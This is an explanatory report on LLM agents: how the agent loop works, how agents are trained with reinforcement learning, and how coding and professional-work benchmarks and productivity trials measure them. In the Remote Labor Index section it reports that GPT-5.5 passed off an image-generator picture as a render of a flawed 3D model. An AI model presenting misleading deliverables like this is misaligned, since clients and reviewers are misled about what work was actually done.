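# AI agents that do real work: what they can do, which designs are reliable, and where they are heading

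## What an LLM agent is and how it works through a task

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it judges the task finished. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. The model only produces text, so the agent also needs ordinary software to carry out the actions that text specifies, such as opening a file, running a command or looking up a customer. Engineers call this software the harness, or scaffold. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, harness, settings and tool connections as one software system, because the agent's behavior depends on all of them. The same model can therefore do well in one harness and badly in another. Anthropic,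 which develops the Claude models, reports from its own experiments that harness design has a substantial effect on long coding jobs.

A plain chatbot answers and stops. If someone pastes in an invoice, it returns a summary, and the person still has to open the accounts and do the checking. With an agent, the results of each action feed back into the model's next choice. ChatGPT and its rivals now also search the web and run code, so the same product can act as either.

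Agents are easily confused with workflows, since companies often sell both under the name "agent". Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes them by who controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, a developer fixes that order in code and calls the model at some of the steps. For example, one call drafts a text, a program checks its length, and a second call translates it. In an agent, the model decides which step to take next. Workflows are more predictable, but the guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can know in advance how many steps the work will take.

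### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text the model receives. It contains general instructions, the agent's permissions, the folder it is working in, the user's request, and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a set of arguments. For example, the tool for running commands takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Parts of the prompt also have a rank, so the developer's instructions take priority over the user's.

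Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one after another. Converted back into text, the new tokens are either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model. In Codex, every such request is self-contained, so the model's only record of what it just did is the text the harness sends back.

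The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as a report of finished work or a question for the user. According to Anthropic, developers also commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. This prevents a stuck agent from running forever.

A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including every action, result and piece of written reasoning. As it grows, it takes up more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, so Bolin says managing the context window is one of the harness's main functions. When the window fills up, Codex replaces the earlier history with a shorter version and continues.

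### Forty invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk gives an agent a folder of 40 supplier invoices and asks it to match each one to the company's ledger and list any that do not match. The harness gives the agent tools to list the files in a folder, read a file, search the ledger by supplier, amount or month, and write a document. None of these four tools can change the ledger.

The first tool call requests the list of files, and the harness returns 40 names. The second opens an invoice from Calder Office Supply for $1,240.00, dated October 3. The model then writes something like `search_ledger(supplier="Calder Office Supply", month="2026-10")`. The harness runs the search and appends the single row it finds. The amount matches the invoice, so the model moves on to the next file. Most of the trajectory repeats these two steps, reading an invoice and then searching the ledger.

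At one point the model writes the month as "October", and the search tool returns an error with the accepted format. The model corrects the call and tries again. Mistakes like this are easy to fix because the error message shows what was wrong.

Invoice 9 is more dangerous. It comes from North Quay Print, the search returns an empty list, and the model writes that the ledger has no entry. The ledger does have one, under "NorthQuay Print". No tool has failed and no warning appears, so the result looks the same as it would if the entry were missing.

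Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, saw real models make this mistake. The models acted as customer-support agents for a simulated seller of computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the empty result was odd and searched by product name instead. These models date from 2025, but the difference between the two responses still illustrates well what it means for an agent to recover.

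In the invoice task, the model gets a chance to correct its mistake at invoice 17, which is from the same printer as invoice 9. A second empty search result for one supplier is suspicious, so the model drops the name, searches by the amount, $386.50, and finds one row under the other spelling. It then goes back to invoice 9 and finds that entry too. After roughly 90 tool calls, it saves a list and writes a closing message reporting that 36 invoices match, three have ledger entries with a different amount, and one has no entry. The loop stops because that message contains no tool call.

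A workflow could do most of this job. A developer would write a program that calls the model 40 times, once per invoice, to extract the supplier and amount, and ordinary code would look them up. This would be cheaper and run the same way each month. But it would list both North Quay invoices as missing unless the developer had planned for misspelled supplier names.

The agent's flexibility requires extra computation. If each call and its result add 500 tokens, the history is only 45,000 tokens long after 90 rounds. But the harness resends the history so far with every request, so it sends about two million tokens in total, and that total grows with the square of the number of steps. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation because each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, which lets the provider reuse its earlier work. Bolin warns that small changes can prevent this reuse,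 as happened when an early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

### From prompting to training

The pattern of alternating between reasoning and acting goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied the two separately. *ReAct* used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no new training, only a prompt containing a few worked examples in which a person had written down thoughts between the actions. The paper formally describes a thought as another kind of action, one that changes nothing in the outside world but adds text to the context, where it can guide the next step.

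With one or two examples, this method beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 points in a simulated web shop. But on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model answered 27.4% correctly when it could look things up and 29.4% when it reasoned only from memory. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues examined, invented facts caused 56% of those without lookups and none of those with lookups. However, 47% of the failures with lookups were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

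Researchers disagree about whether the alternation itself produced the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments with the same household game, performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that such prompting teaches a model to plan. It applies less to later agents, which learn during training to use tools and need no worked examples of the same task.

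The first agents to reach a wide audience had no such training. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into subtasks and work through them unattended. It became very popular among programmers within weeks, but it often got stuck repeating a subtask because it had lost track of what it had already done. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried it and a similar program, BabyAGI, that April and found no practical use that either handled well.

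The main change afterwards was in the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its R1 model in January 2025 and showed that reasoning-like behavior can develop this way (Raschka, *The State Of LLMs 2025*). The scores came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was right. By the end of that year, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling this kind of training the new major stage in building a model (quoted in Willison 2025).

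*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out the common method. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a checking program, the verifier, gives each a reward r. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the others:

A = (r − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries the invoice task eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each of the two attempts that get the list right and 0 for each of the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two good attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six bad ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the good attempts more likely and every token in the bad ones less likely.

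With this formula, every advantage is zero if all eight attempts fail or all succeed, and the model learns nothing. Useful training tasks are therefore ones the model solves on some attempts but not others. Because one score covers the whole trajectory, a bad step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the good ones.

The method needs a verifier, which is easier to write for mathematics and code than for office work. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) extends the method to tasks in Atlassian's workplace software, using a program that checks which tool calls the model made, in what order and with what arguments. The check takes less than a second and never touches the live software. For tasks without a single right result, *CM2* (2026) replaces the verifier with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each turn. A small model trained this way, with another language model simulating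 the tools, scored 8 to 12 points higher on three tests of tool use than the same model trained only on examples. It is still unclear how much of that gain carries over to real company systems, where tools fail in ways no simulation includes.

### Agents in use in late 2026

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are the most established kind. *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex’s lunch* (Pal, 2026) describes a new competitor from DeepSeek that aims to spot problems in code and suggest fixes without waiting for a developer's request.

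Office agents have grown out of the same tools. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), many new Codex users are not programmers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released desktop agent apps this year. OpenAI describes an agent in its sales team that researches potential customers, scores them, writes to the promising ones and updates the customer database.

Browser agents use websites by clicking and typing as a person would. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early example, and Anthropic has Claude for Chrome. Other agents are built into software that companies already buy. *The 10 Hottest Agentic AI Agents, Tools And Products Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and Databricks' Genie One among them.

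As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models behind such products are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models and Google's Gemini 4.

### How researchers score agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, for comparing agents. Ritchie and colleagues built theirs from 150 support tasks in the simulated computer-parts shop. In December 2025, the best model they tested, GPT-5.2, had a pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of roughly 60%. That figure measures the model and its harness together, so a different harness could change it.

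Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes three ways to judge whether an agent succeeded, which are checks by a program, by another language model and by a person. Programs are fast and consistent, but they can reject a good solution that takes an unexpected form. Human experts are slow and expensive, but developers use their judgments as the standard for calibrating language-model graders. A language model can grade open-ended work if it has a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the invoices, the rubric might require the report to name the one invoice without an entry, give both figures for each of the three mismatches, and flag no invoice that matches. A grader can require the work to meet every criterion or to reach a set number of points.

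What the grader checks also matters. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Tests can also fail an agent that found a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected answer. When a leading model never succeeds at a task in many attempts, the company first suspects a problem with the task rather than the model.

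Because models vary from run to run, researchers often repeat each task and report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests and keep whichever version works, while a clerk who hands over a new folder of invoices every month and would rather not check the results needs pass^k.

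## Software engineering

Programmers were the first professionals to use agents heavily, largely because their work already suited systems that read and write text. Source code is text, and developers can run almost every part of a project from a command line, where the commands and results are also text, so an agent needs no screen or mouse. Terminal-Bench, a series of tests for agents, started from this idea and has since applied it to work other than coding.

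Programmers also write automatic tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for an invoicing program might apply a 15% discount to $19.90 and fail unless the result is $16.92. An agent can run many such tests in a minute and use the error messages to correct its work. Version control software, usually Git, stores earlier versions of a project's files, so a developer can easily discard an agent's bad changes. It cannot reverse what the code does elsewhere, such as deleting customer records from a live database.

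The same tests can serve as the verifier in reinforcement learning, and public projects provide many old bugs to train on. Finished software can also be turned into tasks. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version, recommends such tasks for training because their many automatic checks can reward partial progress. More reinforcement learning can still improve models that have already had a lot of it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its SWE-2 model from Kimi K3, an open model that had already been heavily trained this way on code. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that another round added five to six points on many benchmarks.

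By early 2026, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

### From bug report to pull request

Suppose a user of an open-source invoicing program reports that a 15% discount on $19.90 gives $16.91, a cent too little. Programmers call such a report an issue. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project's code, passes the issue to an agent. The agent has a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history) and tools for editing files and running commands.

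The agent searches the files for "discount", finds the function that calculates it and reads the code that uses it. Then it writes a test with the numbers from the bug report and runs it. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the bug and can use the test to check its fix. The function cuts off fractions of a cent. The agent changes it to round them instead, and the new test passes.

The agent then runs the project's other tests to check whether the change has broken anything. One fails because a monthly report had been adding the missing cents back. The agent corrects the report too, saves its work on a branch (a line of development separate from the main version) and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short explanation. The maintainer can merge it into the main version, send it back with comments or reject it.

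All the tests now pass, but the change may still be poor. The program may calculate refunds with its own copy of the same faulty formula. The issue didn't mention refunds and no test covers them, so the agent's results don't reveal the problem. The agent may also have written a rounding function when the project already had one, so somebody now has to maintain both.

### SWE-bench Verified and its limits

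Until early 2026, the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past issues from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of edits). The grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before it and should still pass.

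The best models of early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of the issues. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

OpenAI had already given up on the benchmark as a measure of frontier progress. In February, the company argued that poor test design and contamination had undermined it (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering them. OpenAI traces the design problems to the source of the tasks. After a long discussion with the maintainers, a contributor writes tests to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different fix that works just as well.

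A patch can also pass the tests even though a maintainer would reject it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treated 68% as the ceiling and scaled the models' acceptance rates to it, so a model with a 34% rate would be scored as 50%.

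Even with this allowance, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's score. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favored the models. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence of the size of the gap today. The cause of the gap remains, because a test still checks only what its writer thought of.

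### Tests that still separate models

FrontierCode is designed to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks from projects they maintain, at over 40 hours per task. Each task has blocking criteria, which cover faults that would make the maintainer refuse the change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for quality. The instructions are deliberately short, so the agent has to work out from the existing code what a human contributor would be expected to know.

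The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. It puts new weight on thoroughness, including whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also finds the same bug in similar code nearby. The refund formula would be a typical case.

Each task in Terminal-Bench comes with its own computer environment, a solution written by a person and a set of tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). In one task from version 4.0, the agent has to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, to make it at least 5,000 times faster at checking whether two networks have the same structure. The results must match the original's, including for empty networks. The prompt states these requirements, so the difficulty is in the engineering, and the agent has little to guess about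 what the user wants.

The 113 tasks in DeepSWE v1.1 require larger patches than those in the original FrontierCode. OpenAI tests agents on database migrations, in which the agent moves stored data and the code that depends on it to a new system or layout. Outsiders cannot rerun these tests because the tasks are internal to OpenAI.

The table combines scores, in percent, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Cognition's two reports.

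| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | OpenAI's database migrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 74.1 | 42.8 | 63.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 32.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 72.7 | – | 42.7 |
| SWE-2 | 27.3 | 73.0 | 23.9 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 21.5 | 68.5 | 17.7 | – |

SWE-2 is about level with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but scores less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A buyer who looked only at the DeepSWE scores would see little reason to pay for the more expensive model. DeepSWE still separates weak models from strong ones (SWE-2's predecessor scored 37.7%), but Vellum notes that the uncertainty ranges of several leading models overlap.

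Scores on Terminal-Bench bunched together in the same way, with six recent models scoring between 88% and 93% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 dropped tasks that models had largely mastered. Low scores therefore partly result from this selection, and a score of 58% does not mean that an agent fails at four in ten ordinary command-line jobs.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has the highest FrontierCode 2.0 score that Anthropic lists, at 49.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Since an attempt earns at most full marks and a blocked one earns nothing, Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocking criterion in at least 49% of its attempts. That is a big improvement on Fable 5.1, but a maintainer might still refuse close to half of its changes as first submitted. Good results are also getting cheaper. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance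 at Lower Cost* (2026), the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models came within half a point of the other on this test at about a fifth of the cost.

The instructions can matter too. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it added instructions to reuse existing functions, follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated cleanup. Any team can give its agent similar instructions, and many already keep them in a file in their repository.

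### Do agents make developers faster?

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to test whether AI speeds up software developers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers had believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). This is a good reason to distrust the many reports of huge gains that are based on how fast the work felt.

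A second trial began in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. For those 10, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks with AI took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

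METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

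Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers switched to another job while an agent worked and then struggled to say how long the first one had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a measured productivity gain, and the width of the interval is enough to justify the warning. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The higher figure supports METR's suspicion that leaving such tasks out lowered the average, but the data don't include the tasks that nobody submitted.

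Other methods give much higher figures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR employees, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the employees actually spent. METR regards this as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People also use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so some of the time counted as saved would never have been spent.

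Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no wordier, but the maintainers' complaints about wordy patches are one reason to doubt the second assumption. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

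Agents probably now save experienced developers time. Even trials biased against AI, which first found a slowdown, later found a probable speedup, and the models have improved a great deal since then. How much time agents save is still unknown.

### Who gets good results

How much a person gets from a coding agent depends on what they know about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a model read and sorted the transcripts.

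People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response, and each instruction led to around 10 actions by the agent.

The model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, based on how precise their instructions were, what they asked the agent to check, and who corrected whom. This understanding is separate from programming ability. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and then spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

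Sessions counted as verified successes if the user seemed to have reached their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit came from knowing the subject reasonably well, and mastery added less. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

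Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related occupations and 29% for those in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that experience directing people may help, but also that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied, which would count as evidence of success.

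The main finding has a similar problem, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. A user who writes clearly and confirms each result could be rated higher on both. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. It also could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

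During those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and configuring software grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing doubled to about 20%.

### What developers can delegate

Agents are most useful when a developer can state the goal fully and a program can check the result. Such tasks include fixing bugs that a test can reproduce, speed improvements with a fixed target, and many migrations, where the new system's output can be checked against the old one's. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes migrations by the company's own engineers that would otherwise have been infeasible. Both reports come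 from Anthropic, which sells the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on OpenAI's migration tasks, which is a reason to compare the old and new systems carefully before switching over.

Private company code is harder to delegate because it follows many rules specific to the business. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on ten tasks from companies' private codebases, including billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. The best performer, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the agents could not have memorized the solutions from public code, and errors in such work cost money.

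Cognition, which has a commercial incentive to be optimistic, reports that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Developers therefore still need to decide what to build, set the limits and review the design before merging. In the invoicing project, a maintainer could safely let an agent find and fix the rounding error, then ask it to look for the same formula elsewhere. But someone who knows the business would have to decide whether to correct invoices that customers have already paid.

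## Professional and freelance projects

Most computer work outside software can't be checked with automatic tests the way code can. No script can check whether an animated advertisement makes a company look trustworthy, so researchers scoring such work must choose a judge and a standard as well as the jobs. These choices greatly affect the results. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in a test called GDPval, but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

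OpenAI built GDPval. RLI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train AI models, made APEX-Agents, and the research firm SemiAnalysis made GDPx. Agents' Last Exam covers workflows from 55 branches of industry. For its Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own employees do.

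| Test | Source of the tasks | What the agent delivers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Mostly office files | Human experts prefer the agent's work to a professional's, or call it a tie |
| RLI | Freelancers' past projects | 3D models, designs, video, audio and more | Human evaluators rate the work at least as good as the freelancer's |
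| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | Mostly a written answer | A language model checks the answer against a rubric |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional workflows | Results that can be verified | The task passes; a separate score gives partial credit |
| GDPx | 14 specialized data companies helped make them | Work in 11 fields, from chip design to law | All-or-nothing grading in law and finance |
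| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's regular work | Graphics, short reports, data tools, research plans | The work meets every criterion for an employee |

### Office work from a written brief

OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a potential client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and delivers an Excel file.

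By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied another 14%. The less powerful standard version of GPT-5.2 had won 50% and tied 21%. Brand and Burnham count ties as successes because some work, such as a correct quote, leaves little room for improvement.

They also point out that more than half of the tasks depend on research on the live web, so the tasks can go out of date. About 5% are written as if it were still an earlier date. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but an agent can now look up what happened. GDPval was already the closest to saturation of the three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

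APEX-Agents has shorter tasks, taking an expert about two hours on average, but the agent has to find the right material first. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The folder contains details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. The best model in February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 30% on APEX-Agents.

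That doesn't mean agents could do 30% of a junior banker's or lawyer's tasks. The developers used language models to make the tasks harder during review, so they may be more difficult than ordinary work. The harness may also have lowered the models' scores. It offered 79 tools, many of them thin wrappers around standard Python libraries that the models had already learned to use. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code would have scored higher.

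### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses work that somebody has already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for $41 on average. After several rounds of checks and some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, called the human deliverable.

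The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. In total, they took people more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The average project took 28.9 hours, but the median was only 11.5 because a few very long jobs raise the average. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent a reported 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

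An evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's in a web viewer, and gives the agent's work one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would reject the work, the middle grade means it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and the top grade means it is better than the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work gets one of the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce a design that no professional would hand over.

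The reported agreement rate between evaluators was more than 94%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all the deliverables failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. With 240 projects, chance could easily move the 15.8% figure by four or five points, but it cannot explain the rise from six projects to 38.

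Some early reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5's completion rate as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above those of the other models.

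Some of the progress since October came from giving agents more time, better tools and feedback on their work. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A separate critic agent sent weak work back for revision. The models clearly improved too. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with these advantages, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. However, its spending limit was $150 per project instead of $50, partly because its tokens cost more.

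Three of the projects show how agents still fail. In the first, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The agent received a reference photo and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but on closer inspection, the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, which a jeweler would not accept.

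Another client, a tree-care company, needed an animated advertisement about a minute long. The agent received only a recording of the voiceover, so it had to invent the scenes, draw them and match them to the narration. The newer models produced smoother movement and timed it better to the voiceover.

The third job was to turn a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements into a clean floor plan, with furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. Someone who looked only at the picture could have approved it and discovered the problem later, when a builder needed the model.

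The Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's three deliverables would pass as finished work. Such deliverables can still save a professional some time, but RLI does not measure the time saved. A floor plan that needs ten minutes of corrections counts as a failure, just like an empty file.

Mazeika and colleagues also define a measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It compares the cost of finishing all 240 projects by the cheapest successful method with the cost of using only freelancers:

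autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the freelancers' costs)

If an agent finishes a $600 project for $50, the total falls by $550. If every agent fails, the total stays at the freelancer's price. The formula leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent finding out that they failed. At Fable 5's success rate, a client would have to review about six deliverables for each one worth accepting. If every attempt used the full $150 limit, the agent's fees would come to about $950 per accepted project, while the average freelance project cost $633. The real fees were lower because most attempts stayed under the limit. Still, delegating every project to an agent would be a poor way to save money. An agent makes more sense for the kinds of project where a client already knows that it usually succeeds.

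The July results no longer show what the best models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

### Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks whose results can be verified. It reports a pass rate and a score that gives credit for partly finished work. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led with a 24.0% pass rate and a mean score of 42.8%, and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most of the models and harnesses tested passed no tasks at the hardest of the three difficulty levels.

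On the current leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of 122 public tasks and has a score of 77.4%. That pass rate is nearly double the June result of 24.0%, but the two results may not cover the same work. No whole number of passes out of 122 gives 24.0%, so the June result must come from a different number of tasks or from an average of several runs. Without scores for an older model on the new version, we can't tell much from the two figures about how fast agents are improving.

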